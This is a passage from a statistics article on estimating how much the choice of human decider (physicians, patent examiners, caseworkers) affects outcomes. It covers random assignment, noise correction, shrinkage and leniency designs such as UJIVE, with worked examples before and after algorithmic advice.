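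Between midnight and 7 am, a single physician had to see everyone, so physicians could not choose their patients. This is a better reason to trust the night-time comparison than the F tests, none of which was significant. Chang and Obermeyer take the insignificant tests as a sign that patients no longer differed systematically between physicians. But only 40,925 visits fell in those hours, and the excess of F over 1 shrinks in proportion to the number of cases. If physicians had sorted patients by age as strongly at night as by day, F would have been about 1.2, which is what Chang and Obermeyer found. For urgency, F would have been about 1.6 but was 1.3, so that sorting probably did weaken.

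### Who counts as the decider

The decision-maker named in a file may be the one who closed the case rather than the one first assigned to it. Righi and Simcoe's data list the examiner at the time of the final decision, or in January 2015 for pending applications, and don't show transfers. If examiners transfer difficult applications to colleagues, the recorded names reflect that sorting even when the original assignment was random.

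When cases change hands, the remedy is to compare decision-makers by the cases they were first given, whoever decided them in the end. This keeps the comparison as good as random but understates the gap between decision-makers. Suppose the two hotline caseworkers, who screen in 40% and 60% of reports, each pass a random tenth of their reports to the other. Grouped by who first received them, the reports are screened in at rates of 42% and 58%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. A study should therefore report how many cases change hands, and for which decision-makers. It should also check for missing names, such as those of supervisors in some child-protection records. Dropping those cases is harmless only if the reason the names are missing has nothing to do with who decided or what they decided.

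When a group makes the decision, it is simplest to treat the whole group as the unit of analysis, provided that cases reach groups by chance. One member's effect can be estimated only if membership rotates in a way unrelated to the cases. In Chang and Obermeyer's study, physicians worked with about 50 physician assistants and more than 200 trainees, whose schedules were unrelated to the physicians' schedules. The same people rarely worked together repeatedly, so the assistants' habits mostly averaged out.

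In a panel that votes, a member changes the result only when the others are split. If two colleagues each grant half of all cases independently, they split half the time, so replacing a third member who grants 40% of cases with one who grants 60% raises the panel's grant rate by 10 points rather than 20. The increase is smaller if the two colleagues agree more often.

### What an algorithm does to the assignment

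Software can ruin the comparison between decision-makers by changing which cases each one receives, even if it leaves their habits unchanged. *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that in October 2020 the patent office began routing applications with an algorithm that compared their technology codes with each examiner's past applications. Under such a rule, two examiners in the same art unit and year receive different work by design, and each case an examiner receives makes similar ones more likely to follow. Controlling for art unit and year is then no longer enough to treat assignment as random.

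People could also change which examiner received an application. Supervisors could route applications by hand when examiners needed more work, and examiners could challenge an application's codes, which could send it to someone else if the challenge succeeded. The office paused the transition in August 2022 after some examiners complained of receiving applications they weren't qualified to examine. A study that spans those years has to treat the periods separately.

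*The USPTO's Increased Automation of Patent Assignments*, published in the trade publication IPWatchdog, welcomed the automation because it would make assignment more consistent, perhaps so predictable that outsiders could name the individual examiner in advance. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a rise in the accuracy of one company's prediction tool. But if assignment were perfectly predictable, researchers would have no chance variation to use.

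If the routing rule is known, a researcher needs to control for its inputs. For example, if a hotline sends every report with a score above 15 to senior staff, those reports only allow comparisons among senior staff. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2025) reports that patent examiners now use AI tools to help assess whether inventions are patentable. An office may introduce such advice at about the same time as routing. If the spread across decision-makers changed during that period, a researcher would have to rule out routing as the cause before attributing the change to the advice.

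Automatic clearance is harder to notice because the remaining cases may still be assigned entirely at random. Suppose two caseworkers at a benefits office each receive 1,000 comparable claims. Each caseworker has 600 easy claims and grants them all. Of the other 400, one caseworker grants 100 and the other grants 200. The office then lets software grant the easy claims, and the caseworkers still decide the rest exactly as before.

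| | Before | After, counting only claims that people decide | After, counting all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter caseworker grants | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| More lenient caseworker grants | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 25 points | 10 points |
| Spread σ | 5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points |

The measured spread is now two and a half times as large, although neither person has changed how they decide. If software clears a share $c$ of the caseload, and the deciders had always agreed on those cases, the spread among the remaining cases is $1/(1-c)$ times the old one. Multiplying it by $1-c$ gives the spread for the whole caseload.

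The measured spread can rise while human influence falls. Suppose the stricter caseworker had refused 30 of the easy claims. The gap before clearance would have been 13 points (67% against 80%), and the software would have removed 3 of those points. Yet the gap among the claims people still decide would be 25 points.

A before-and-after study should therefore report the spread for the whole caseload, counting automatic decisions as cases where the choice of human makes no difference. This shows how much the choice of decider still matters to an average applicant. If the records allow it, a researcher can also apply the clearance rule to the old cases and compare only those that would have reached a person in both periods, which shows whether the deciders' behaviour changed.

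Software can also change which cases arrive. IPWatchdog notes that patent lawyers can buy tools that predict the art unit and use them to influence where an application goes. At a hotline, teachers or police might report more borderline cases if they expected a score to sort them. Random assignment within the office keeps the deciders comparable with each other at any one time, but the spreads before and after the software was introduced then describe different cases. A partial remedy is to calculate each decider's rate within bands of the score and average the bands with the same weights in both periods. This works only if the score is calculated the same way in both periods, and it can't correct for changes that the score doesn't capture.

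### When chance governs only part of the caseload

Staff will often say that some cases are assigned by rota and others aren't. The study should then use only the cases assigned by chance. At Chang and Obermeyer's hospital these would be the night-time visits, about 14% of the total. Righi and Simcoe suggest concentrating on computing, where they found little specialisation, and cite a study that used similar tests to find the art units that assign by last digit.

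Tests alone are a poor way to choose units, because a small unit can pass when it has too few cases to reveal a problem. It is safer to confirm the assignment rule with the unit and settle which cases qualify before looking at any decisions. Whether a case qualifies must also depend only on information known before assignment. If a supervisor sends all reports about infants to specialists, the study can drop those reports for everyone. If the supervisor takes back particular reports after the rota has allocated them, dropping them would leave each caseworker with a selected set of cases, so the study should keep them and count them under the caseworker the rota chose.

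If only some cases, such as night-time patients, are assigned as good as randomly, the result applies only to them. Night-time patients may be sicker or simpler to treat than daytime ones, and physicians may decide differently when they work alone. Comparing the randomly assigned cases with the rest by score, type and average decision shows how much the two groups differ, but not what the spread between decision-makers would be among the rest. If the randomly assigned cases are too few or too unusual, the institution can assign cases by lottery.

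## Estimating the spread between deciders without overstating it

Even when cases are assigned perfectly at random, chance gives deciders different grant rates, and the differences across a whole office can look large. Suppose 40 officers have identical standards, and each decides 50 cases drawn at random from a pool in which any of them would grant half. Their observed grant rates will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the highest rate will typically be about 30 points above the lowest, even though the true spread is zero.

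### Subtracting the noise

Let $\theta_j$ be the true leniency of decider $j$, and $\hat\theta_j$ the rate observed over that person's $n_j$ cases. The observed rate equals the true one plus an error from the luck of the draw:

$$\hat\theta_j=\theta_j+e_j.$$

Under random assignment, the error averages zero whether the decider is strict or lenient. It is therefore uncorrelated with $\theta_j$, and the variances add:

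$$\text{observed variance}=\sigma^2+\text{sampling noise}.$$

A single yes-or-no decision has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent decisions has variance $p(1-p)/n$. This is the sampling noise in one decider's rate. With $p=0.5$ and $n=50$, the variance is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.071, the 7 points above. The formula covers both chance differences in which cases arrive and any day-to-day inconsistency in the decider, as long as the decisions are independent.

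To estimate $\sigma^2$, a researcher calculates the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the average noise:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\hat\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat s_j^2,\qquad \hat s_j^2=\frac{\hat\theta_j(1-\hat\theta_j)}{n_j-1}.$$

Here $J$ is the number of deciders, $\bar\theta$ the average of their rates and $\hat s_j$ the standard error of decider $j$'s rate. Dividing by $n_j-1$ rather than $n_j$ corrects for $\hat\theta_j(1-\hat\theta_j)$ being slightly too small on average. In *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, Walters (2024) surveys this method and its extensions for studies of teachers, hospitals, judges and other large sets of similar units, and recommends the subtraction as a simple and transparent starting point.

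### Forty deciders before and after an algorithm

Suppose an office has 40 deciders. Each decides 200 comparable cases in the year before an algorithm begins to advise them and 200 in the year after. The average grant rate is 50% in both years, and the standard deviation of the observed rates falls from 6.0 points to 4.0.

The noise variance is 0.25/200 = 0.00125. In squared percentage points, which are easier to read, that is 12.5. The observed variance is 36 before and 16 after, so

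$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{before}}=36-12.5=23.5,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{after}}=16-12.5=3.5.$$

The corrected spread falls from about 4.8 points to 1.9. Multiplying it by the factor of 1.13 derived earlier gives the expected gap between two randomly drawn deciders, which falls from 5.5 points to 2.1. The corrected figures fall by about 60%. The raw figures fall by only a third, which understates the drop here because both years contain the same amount of noise.

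Caseloads usually change when a new tool is introduced. If the algorithm lets each decider handle 800 cases, the noise variance drops to 3.1, and the deciders' observed rates move closer together even if nobody decides differently.

| Period | Cases per decider | Observed standard deviation | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 6.0 points | 4.8 points |
| After, habits unchanged | 800 | 5.2 points | 4.8 points |
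| After, habits converging | 800 | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| After, smaller caseloads | 100 | 6.0 points | 3.3 points |

In the second row, the raw standard deviation falls by 14% even though the deciders haven't changed. In the last row, it stays the same even though the true spread has fallen by a third. An observed value of 4.0 points corresponds to a true spread of 3.6 points with 800 cases per decider, but 1.9 with 200.

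A change in the average grant rate has a similar effect. If the rate fell from 50% to 10% with 200 cases per decider, the noise variance would fall from 12.5 to 4.5. The observed standard deviation would then fall from 6.0 to 5.3 points, even if the true spread between deciders stayed the same.

### Multiplying two halves of the caseload

The subtraction depends on having the right formula for the noise. There is a way to avoid the formula altogether. The researcher splits each decider's cases at random into two halves and calculates a rate for each half. Both rates contain the same true leniency, but their errors come from different cases and are unrelated. The covariance between the two sets of rates therefore estimates $\sigma^2$ directly:

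$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\hat\theta_{jA}-\bar\theta_A)(\hat\theta_{jB}-\bar\theta_B).$$

Suppose the office average is 50% in both halves. An officer who grants 58% in one half and 52% in the other contributes 8 × 2 = 16 to the sum. An officer who grants 53% and 46% contributes 3 × (−4) = −12. If all the differences were due to luck, the positive and negative products would cancel out across the office.

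A single split wastes information, and in the "after" year of the example it would give a standard error about a quarter larger than the subtraction does. The result also depends on how the cases happened to be divided, so two researchers with the same data could report different spreads. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results fixes both problems. For simple rates, the average over all possible splits is essentially the same as the answer from subtracting the noise.

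The method is most useful when the formula is doubtful, as with costs or lengths of stay, or when an office hands out cases in batches. Each batch has to go entirely into one half. If a Monday batch of similar cases were divided between the two, its chance makeup would affect both halves and would be wrongly included in the product as leniency.

When cases are split by date, the covariance between officers' January-to-June and July-to-December rates reflects only the differences between officers that persist from one half-year to the next. If officers' standards drift, this covariance will be smaller than the one from a random split, and the difference between the two shows how much they drift.

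### Leaving out each case when there are many controls

Most studies compare deciders within an office, month or shift, and many also adjust for features of the case. Each decider's effect then comes from a regression with perhaps hundreds of controls, so its sampling variance is no longer $p(1-p)/n$.

A common shortcut assumes that every decision is equally noisy and estimates one variance from the whole dataset. Adjusted R² makes the same assumption. The shortcut fails for the same reason as the pooled F test, because large offices dominate the estimate of the noise. Suppose half the deciders handle 20 cases each in small offices that grant 50%, and the others handle 200 each in large offices that grant 10%. Even if deciders in the same office don't differ, noise gives their grant rates an average variance of about 65 squared percentage points. The shortcut removes only about 29, so the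 remaining 36 would be mistaken for a real standard deviation of 6 points between deciders.

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, solve this by estimating the noise separately for every case. For case $i$, they fit the regression to all the other cases, use it to predict the decision $y_i$, and multiply the decision by the prediction error:

$$\hat\sigma_i^2=y_i\,(y_i-\hat y_{-i}).$$

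The decision consists of a predictable part and noise. Because the prediction $\hat y_{-i}$ comes entirely from other cases, its errors are unrelated to the noise in case $i$. On average, only that noise multiplied by itself remains, which is the variance the researcher needs. One such estimate is very imprecise, but the errors average out over thousands of cases. The corrected spread is then

$$\hat\sigma^2=\text{raw variance of estimated effects}-\sum_i B_i\,\hat\sigma_i^2,$$

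where the weight $B_i$ measures how much the noise in case $i$ adds to the raw variance. It depends only on who handled which cases and on the controls, so the researcher can calculate it exactly.

The procedure requires fitting the regression only once, because the leave-out prediction error equals the ordinary one divided by $1-P_i$, where $P_i$ is the case's leverage, meaning how strongly its outcome determines its own prediction. With no controls, the procedure reduces to the subtraction described above, weighted by caseload, with a separate noise estimate for each decider. Kline and colleagues also give an approximation for very large datasets, which took under an hour on a model with about 15 million parameters.

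The leave-out method, applied to Italian wage records, attributed substantially less of the difference in pay to firms than either the uncorrected estimates or the equal-variance shortcut did. When chance affects several observations together, the method has to leave out the whole group at once. Ignoring this in the Italian data led to overestimates of the variance between firms. An office that assigns cases by the shift would likewise need to leave out the entire shift.

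Noise also makes real differences look less consistent than they are. When firms' pay effects were estimated separately for younger and older workers, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.54 before correction for noise but nearly 0.9 after it. Likewise, if each of the 40 deciders kept exactly the same rank after the algorithm arrived, the true correlation between the two years would be 1, but the observed rates would correlate at only about 0.38. A researcher who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that the algorithm had changed the deciders' ranking.

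Leave-out estimation fails when a case has a leverage of one, for example when it is the only case in its shift and each shift has its own control. Removing the case leaves nothing to predict it from. Kline and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate for such data. The researcher has to drop these cases or use broader controls, and the result then describes a slightly different set of cases. In a model without controls, each decider needs at least two cases for the estimate and at least four for a standard error that isn't too large.

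Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave out each case's own decision for another purpose, to keep it from contaminating the measure of leniency in a study of the effects of decisions.

### Groups linked by only a few deciders

Suppose an office has 20 day officers, 20 night officers, and one officer who has worked both shifts. Night cases may be stronger or weaker than day cases, so the regression includes a control for the shift. Only the cases of the officer who worked both shifts make it possible to separate the difference between shifts from the difference between the two groups of officers.

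If that person decided 50 cases on each shift, their two rates would typically differ by about 10 points by chance alone. An error of that size would raise or lower every night officer's estimated rate relative to every day officer's. Even if all the officers were alike, it would produce a spread of 5 points, slightly more than the whole true spread in the example of the 40 deciders.

Subtracting each officer's own squared standard error doesn't properly correct the estimated spread, because the officers share the error. As a check, Walters suggests comparing this simple correction with the full one, which allows for correlated errors. Leave-out estimation is right on average, but the estimate still depends on the square of one badly measured number. Kline and colleagues call such weak links bottlenecks. In their simulations, estimates with a bottleneck didn't follow a normal distribution,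 so the usual interval of two standard errors either side is unreliable. They propose a special interval for these cases.

To measure who decides, it is often better to calculate the spread among day officers and among night officers separately, then average the two, because the two groups mostly could not have received the same cases. The average doesn't show whether night officers as a group are more lenient, but a comparison through one shared colleague could hardly have established that anyway.

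### Random-effects models

Many researchers will first try a random-effects model, which statistical packages may call a "mixed" or "multilevel" model. It assumes that the deciders' true effects come from a normal distribution and finds the mean and variance that best fit the data. With equal caseloads and no controls, the result is nearly the same as subtracting the noise.

With unequal caseloads, the model gives more weight to deciders with many cases, because their rates are more reliable. This makes the estimate more precise if caseload is unrelated to leniency, but the two are often related. For example, experienced officers may handle more cases and have similar standards, while newcomers handle few and vary widely. The model would then mostly describe the experienced officers. Walters recommends checking whether deciders' rates, and their squared distances from the average after subtracting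 noise, vary with their standard errors. If they do, unweighted estimates are safer, though less precise.

The way a study adjusts for controls can also bias the estimated spread. Some studies first remove the influence of the controls from each decision, ignoring who made it, and then average what remains for each decider. Walters shows that this works if the deciders' leniency is unrelated to the controls. If lenient officers tend to work nights, a night-shift control estimated this way absorbs part of their leniency, and the estimated spread is too small. Including an indicator for each decider in the same regression as the controls avoids this. An ordinary random-effects model also assumes that leniency is unrelated to the controls, unless the researcher relaxes that assumption.

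Models for yes-or-no decisions tend to give the spread in log-odds. A spread of 0.2 in log-odds corresponds to about 5 percentage points near a grant rate of 50%, but only about 1.8 points near 10%. When the average rate changes, a researcher who compares the spread before and after can therefore reach a different conclusion in log-odds than in percentage points.

### Negative estimates

The corrected variance is negative whenever the observed variance is smaller than the expected noise. This happens about half the time if the deciders are identical, and it can also happen if the real differences between them are small. In the "after" year of the example, a true spread of 1.9 points would give a negative estimate about one time in six.

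*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measures how much the verdicts of language models acting as judges depend on the prompt. In a control experiment, the prompts had different labels but identical text, so the true variation between them was zero. With two calls to a model for each combination, the raw estimate of the variation was 0.0406 and the corrected estimate was −0.0053. The raw estimate moved closer to zero as the number of calls rose.

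An institution can run the same kind of control on its own records by shuffling the deciders' names, as in the permutation test, and recalculating the corrected variance after each shuffle. The results should centre on zero, and if they don't, the noise correction is wrong.

A negative variance estimate should stay in the results with its standard error. Replacing it with zero does little harm for one office, but it biases any average across offices upward. If twenty offices each had 40 identical deciders with 200 cases each, setting the negative estimates to zero would give an average variance of about 1.1 squared points, which would look like a spread of about 1 point where there is none. Many random-effects programs make this replacement automatically.

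An estimate far below zero suggests that decisions aren't independent. Perhaps officers work towards a target grant rate, or the office divides strong and weak cases evenly among officers, so grant rates vary less than the formula assumes. The noise then needs a different estimate, based on how the office works.

### How uncertain the spread is

The spread is harder to estimate than an average, since it depends on how far apart a limited number of people are. If the observed rates are roughly normal, the standard error of the estimated variance is

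$$\text{SE}(\hat\sigma^2)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{J-1}}\times(\text{observed variance}).$$

The formula uses the observed variance rather than the corrected one because subtracting the noise shifts the estimate without making it more certain. The noise term is known quite accurately, since it comes from all 8,000 decisions in a year. Walters gives a version for unequal caseloads.

With 40 deciders, the multiplier is 0.226, so the variance is 23.5 before the algorithm, with a standard error of 8.2, and 3.5 after it, with a standard error of 3.6. The variance after the algorithm is less than one standard error from zero. If all 40 deciders had become identical, an observed standard deviation of 4.0 points or more would occur about 11% of the time. But the data are also compatible with a substantial spread. A 95% interval for the spread, based on the normal distribution, runs from 3.4 to 6.8 points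 before the algorithm and from 0 to 3.7 points after it. Reporting that the algorithm eliminated the differences between deciders would therefore be a mistake.

The evidence that the spread fell at all is stronger, though not by much. The variance fell by 20 squared points, and the standard error of the fall is

$$\sqrt{8.2^2+3.6^2}\approx 8.9.$$

The fall in variance is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which would usually count as statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38 squared points, so the true fall could be tiny or larger than the whole estimated variance before the algorithm.

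That result also depends on the shape of the distribution, because a few unusually strict or lenient officers make the variance much less certain. If the true effects followed a double-exponential distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal one, the standard error of the fall would be about 11 and the fall would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

The standard error also depends on whether the question concerns only these 40 deciders. The formula treats them as a sample from a larger group, such as the people the office might have hired. If the question concerns only these 40, their true effects are fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from the cases they happened to receive. Kline and colleagues take this view. The standard error of the fall is then about 7.1, and the fall is 2.8 standard errors from zero. A manager who wants to know what happened in this office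 can use this smaller standard error. Predicting the algorithm's effect on other staff requires the larger one, and one office would still be a weak basis for that prediction.

More cases per decider help as long as noise makes up much of the observed variance. If each decider had handled 800 cases in the "after" year, with the same true spread of 1.9 points, the standard error of the variance would have fallen from 3.6 to 1.5. The variance would then be 2.3 standard errors from zero, so an institution that can plan its assignments should settle the caseload in advance. Beyond a certain point, only more deciders help. Even with unlimited cases, an estimate of a wider group's spread based on a sample of 40 people would have a standard error of about 11% of the spread.

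Precision controls can partly substitute for a larger caseload. Suppose the algorithm's score, calculated before assignment, explains half of the variation in decisions in the second year. Adjusting for it would cut the noise variance from 12.5 to about 6.3 and the standard error from 3.6 to 2.2. This adjustment is likely to help most after the algorithm is introduced, when decisions follow the score more closely.

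### Judging one decider

The spread describes the office as a whole, but a manager may also want to know about a particular officer, such as one who granted 62% of cases in an office that averages 50%. Some of the 12-point difference is probably luck, especially if the manager noticed the officer because the figure was high.

Empirical Bayes methods use the whole office to estimate how much of it is luck. They first estimate the spread of true effects and then pull each person's observed rate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In its simplest form,

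$$\theta_j^*=\lambda_j\hat\theta_j+(1-\lambda_j)\bar\theta,\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s_j^2}.$$

The weight $\lambda_j$ is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences. In the example, it is 23.5/36 = 0.65 before the algorithm and 3.5/16 = 0.22 after. The best estimate of the officer's true rate is therefore 57.8% if the 62% was observed before the algorithm and 52.6% if it was observed after. An officer with fewer cases would have a smaller weight, so their estimate would be closer to the average.

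A researcher can check the calculation on new cases. If those cases are decided under the same conditions, an officer's rate on them should be about 65% as far from the office average as the first-year rate was. In *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, Feng and Jaravel (2020) estimated how much US patent examiners affect what happens to patents after they are granted, and tested the estimates out of sample. A one-standard-deviation increase in examiner effects raised citations by 24% and litigation by 64%. The tests showed that shrinkage was particularly important for rare outcomes such as lawsuits. If 1% of patents end up in court, an examiner with 200 patents would have two lawsuits on average, and could easily have none or four by chance. Without shrinkage, the examiner with none would appear to have no risk of litigation, and the examiner with four would appear twice as risky as average.

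Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average across the office. Walters calculates the gain as the share of observed variance that is noise. In the example, shrinkage reduces the average squared error by 35% before the algorithm and by 78% after it. The statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James proved that shrinkage reduces the total error for three or more units even if their true effects don't follow a normal distribution. Their proof assumes that the estimates are equally precise. When precision varies and is related to leniency, the usual formula can do worse than no shrinkage.

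Shrinkage improves estimates on average, but not necessarily for each person. An officer who really does grant 62% of cases will look closer to average than they are. Walters points out that someone who fears a large error for one specific unit could reasonably prefer the unshrunken figure. For an office reviewing all its staff, shrinkage is the better choice because it protects people with few cases from being singled out for bad luck. If an officer's job is at stake, the shrunken estimate should come with its margin of error. The officer's second-year estimate of 52.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, isn't enough to establish that they are more lenient than average.

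The right cut-off for flagging the office's most extreme deciders depends on whether it is worse to flag someone wrongly or to miss an extreme decider. If wrongly flagging someone is worse, Walters shows that the office should require stronger evidence and give deciders with small caseloads the benefit of the doubt. If missing an extreme decider is worse, deciders with small caseloads become more likely candidates for a second look.

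### Why shrunken estimates understate the spread

Shrinkage pulls each decider's estimated rate towards the average, so the shrunken rates vary less than the true ones. The variance of the shrunken rates is $\lambda\sigma^2$, the true variance is $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the raw rates is $\sigma^2+s^2$. The shrunken rates therefore understate the spread and the raw rates overstate it, and in a before-and-after comparison the two errors go in opposite directions.

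| Standard deviation of | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 6.0 points | 4.0 points | 33% |
| True effects (corrected spread) | 4.8 points | 1.9 points | 61% |
| Shrunken rates | 3.9 points | 0.9 points | 78% |

A plot of the shrunken rates for each year would show the deciders' rates almost converging in the second year, partly because that year's data are less informative about individuals and the method therefore shrinks their rates more. The corrected variance should be calculated from the unshrunken rates.

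Walters advises using officers' raw rates as the outcome when testing whether experienced officers are more lenient, because shrinking the rates would also shrink the estimated effect of experience. When leniency is used to predict something else, noise in the raw rates biases the estimated effect towards zero, and shrinkage corrects this bias.

### Raw and corrected figures from Boston schools

Walters calculates all three standard deviations for 46 middle schools in Boston. The arithmetic is the same for schools as for officials. He estimates how much each school adds to its pupils' mathematics scores, adjusting for their earlier scores and background. The scores are scaled so that their standard deviation among the city's pupils is 1.

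The estimated school effects had a raw standard deviation of 0.221, and the average squared standard error was 0.010. The corrected figure is therefore

$$\sqrt{0.221^2-0.010}=0.197.$$

Removing noise lowers the variance from 0.049 to 0.039, or by about a fifth. The shrunken estimates had a standard deviation of 0.180. Walters also found little sign that schools' effects were related to the precision of their estimates, which supports using the simple formula.

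Noise mattered much less in Boston than in the example of the 40 deciders, where it accounted for a third of the observed variance before the algorithm and more than three quarters after. Differences between the schools' pupils mattered far more. The schools' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 before any adjustment for their pupils. Adjusting for the pupils cut this to 0.221, and removing the noise then cut it only to 0.197. Families don't choose schools by lottery, and correcting for noise doesn't remove the resulting differences between pupils.

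## Using strict and lenient deciders to test whether overrides improve outcomes

A large spread shows that staff influence decisions, but not whether anyone benefits. A leniency design uses chance assignment to estimate the effects of a decision, so it can answer part of this question when the decision is whether to override the advice.

### What happens to the close cases

Suppose hotline caseworkers A and B each receive 500 reports that the software advised screening out. A overrides that advice and orders an investigation for 40% of the reports, and B does so for 60%. Over the next year, 35 of the children assigned to A and 25 of those assigned to B are injured. Luck could explain a gap based on so few injuries, but suppose the gap would persist over many more reports.

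B ordered 100 more investigations than A, and 10 fewer children got hurt. If the investigations are the reason, every ten of them prevented one injury:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{difference in injury rates}}{\text{difference in screen-in rates}}=\frac{5\%-7\%}{60\%-40\%}=-10\text{ percentage points}.$$

Comparing investigated families with the others could easily give the opposite answer. Suppose 8% of the investigated children and 4% of the others suffered an injury. Investigation would then appear to raise the risk by 4 points, because caseworkers investigate the families that worry them most. Since investigation actually lowers the risk by 10 points in this example, the comparison has a selection bias of 14 points.

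The leniency design measures the effect of investigation only in the close cases, where the decision depended on which caseworker the family drew, and not for families that both caseworkers would investigate or that neither would. If B would investigate every family that A would, about 200 of the 1,000 families are close cases. A researcher can at least check whether the close cases are unusual. In the data on startups' first patent applications, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between close cases and the whole sample on any of eight features.

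### Four assumptions that advice can strain

A leniency design needs relevance, meaning that in some cases the decision depends on which decider is assigned. Advice can undermine this, because if A and B both start to follow the score, their rates converge and the denominator of the formula approaches zero.

The design also needs independence, meaning that the assignment is unrelated to the case. Even with a lottery, the comparison can lose this property if the researcher selects reports by a risk score that caseworkers changed after assignment. Suppose B often adds missing details to the file, which raises some scores above the cut-off for screening out. The researcher would then be comparing all of A's low-risk families with only some of B's.

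Exclusion requires the decider to affect the outcome only through the decision under study. Suppose B also passes the risk score to the investigator, who then visits sooner. The earlier visits would prevent some injuries, but the formula would attribute all the prevented injuries to the decision to investigate. Similarly, a patent examiner might affect a firm by deciding quickly as well as by granting the patent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest running the same analysis with review speed as the outcome. If lenient examiners are also faster, the design can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the grant.

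The last assumption, monotonicity (no reversals), is that A investigates no family that B would leave alone. This is less plausible when people rely on the advice to different degrees. Suppose A follows the score closely and B relies on the caller's account. In every 100 reports, B investigates 30 families that A would leave alone, and A investigates 10 that B would leave alone. Investigation lowers the risk of injury by 5 points for the 30 families and by 20 points for the 10. Sending the reports to B rather than A prevents 1.5 injuries in the larger group but allows 2 in the smaller one. B orders 20 more investigations and half an injury more occurs, so the formula estimates that investigation raises the risk of injury by 2.5 points, although it lowers the risk for every family.

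Average monotonicity is a weaker condition that is often sufficient when there are many deciders. It allows a stricter decider to say yes to some cases where a more lenient one would say no, but for every case, the deciders who would say yes must be more lenient on average than those who would say no.

### Estimating the effect with many deciders

With more than two deciders, a researcher estimates each one's decision rate, then relates each case's outcome to the rate of the decider assigned to it, with the necessary controls. The standard method is two-stage least squares. Its weakness is that each case's own decision counts towards its decider's rate.

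If 40 caseworkers have identical standards, those who happen to receive more dangerous families will investigate more often and also see more injuries. A researcher would mistake their higher investigation rates for strictness and attribute the injuries to the investigations. This reproduces the full error of the naive comparison. If the caseworkers do differ in strictness, the error is smaller but doesn't disappear.

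Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for its size:

$$\text{bias of two-stage least squares}\approx\frac{\text{bias of ordinary regression}}{E[F]}.$$

Ordinary regression here means the naive comparison. The first-stage statistic F is the variance of the deciders' observed rates divided by the variance that sampling noise alone would produce, and E[F] is its expected value. The full rule also multiplies E[F] by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variance in decisions that the decider explains, which is usually tiny. The rule assumes that all cases are equally noisy, so it is only a rough guide.

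With equal caseloads, the expected F depends directly on the spread:

$$E[F]=\frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{s^2}=1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},$$

where σ² is the between-decider variance and s² the sampling noise. In the example of the 40 deciders with 200 cases each, the observed variance fell from 36 to 16 squared points while the noise stayed at 12.5. F is therefore about 2.9 before the algorithm and 1.3 after. Two-stage least squares keeps about 35% of the naive bias before the algorithm and 78% after it. These percentages are the share of the observed variance that is noise.

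The usual rule of thumb requires a first-stage F-statistic above 10, which keeps the bias below about a tenth of the bias of a naive comparison. Each decider would need about 960 cases to reach that level before the algorithm was introduced and about 6,400 afterwards.

### Leaving out the case's own decision

The remedy is to estimate the decider's leniency from all the other cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a version called UJIVE, the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator ("jackknife" means leaving out one observation at a time). For each case, it runs a regression that excludes that case to estimate how lenient the decider is relative to others who could have received it. Chance variation in one family's danger level then no longer affects both the measure of leniency and the outcome.

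An older method, JIVE, leaves the case out of the decider's rate but not out of the group average subtracted from it. This brings back a bias, typically in the opposite direction to the naive one. The bias is negligible when there are few controls and many deciders who differ widely. In the example, with one control for each quarter of the year, JIVE's bias is about 6% of the naive bias before the algorithm and 58% after, according to a formula derived by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. Researchers who calculate a leave-out rate by hand and plug it into a regression can make the same mistake, so software that does the whole calculation is safer.

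The choice of method also changed the results for startups. The UJIVE estimate was that a first patent raised the chance that a firm would apply for another by 17 percentage points (standard error 5.5). Two-stage least squares gave 23 points (standard error 1.6), almost the same as ordinary regression. A researcher who saw only the two-stage least squares and ordinary regression estimates might have concluded that selection bias was minor and the effect precisely known.

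UJIVE removes the bias but can't supply information that the data lack. If the effect is the same in every case and caseloads are equal, its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{v}{N\sigma^2}\left(1+\frac{1}{E[F]-1}\right)},$$

where N is the total number of cases and v is the variance of the outcome once the effect of the decision is removed. Suppose the 40 deciders are hotline caseworkers, and the injury rates and effects are those of A and B. Then v is about 0.06 and N is 8,000 in each year.

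| | Before the algorithm | After the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spread σ | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| F | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| True effect of investigation on injuries | −10 points | −10 points |
| Average estimate by two-stage least squares | −5 points | +1 point |
| Average estimate by UJIVE | −10 points | −10 points |
| Standard error of UJIVE | 7 points | 32 points |

After the algorithm arrives, two-stage least squares would typically make investigation look useless or slightly harmful. UJIVE would be right on average, but any single estimate could be off by 30 points or more, so the office couldn't tell whether its remaining discretion was saving children or hurting them. The usual standard errors are also doubtful when F is this close to 1. In that case, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest subtracting a hypothetical effect from the outcomes and testing whether the remainder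 is still related to leniency.

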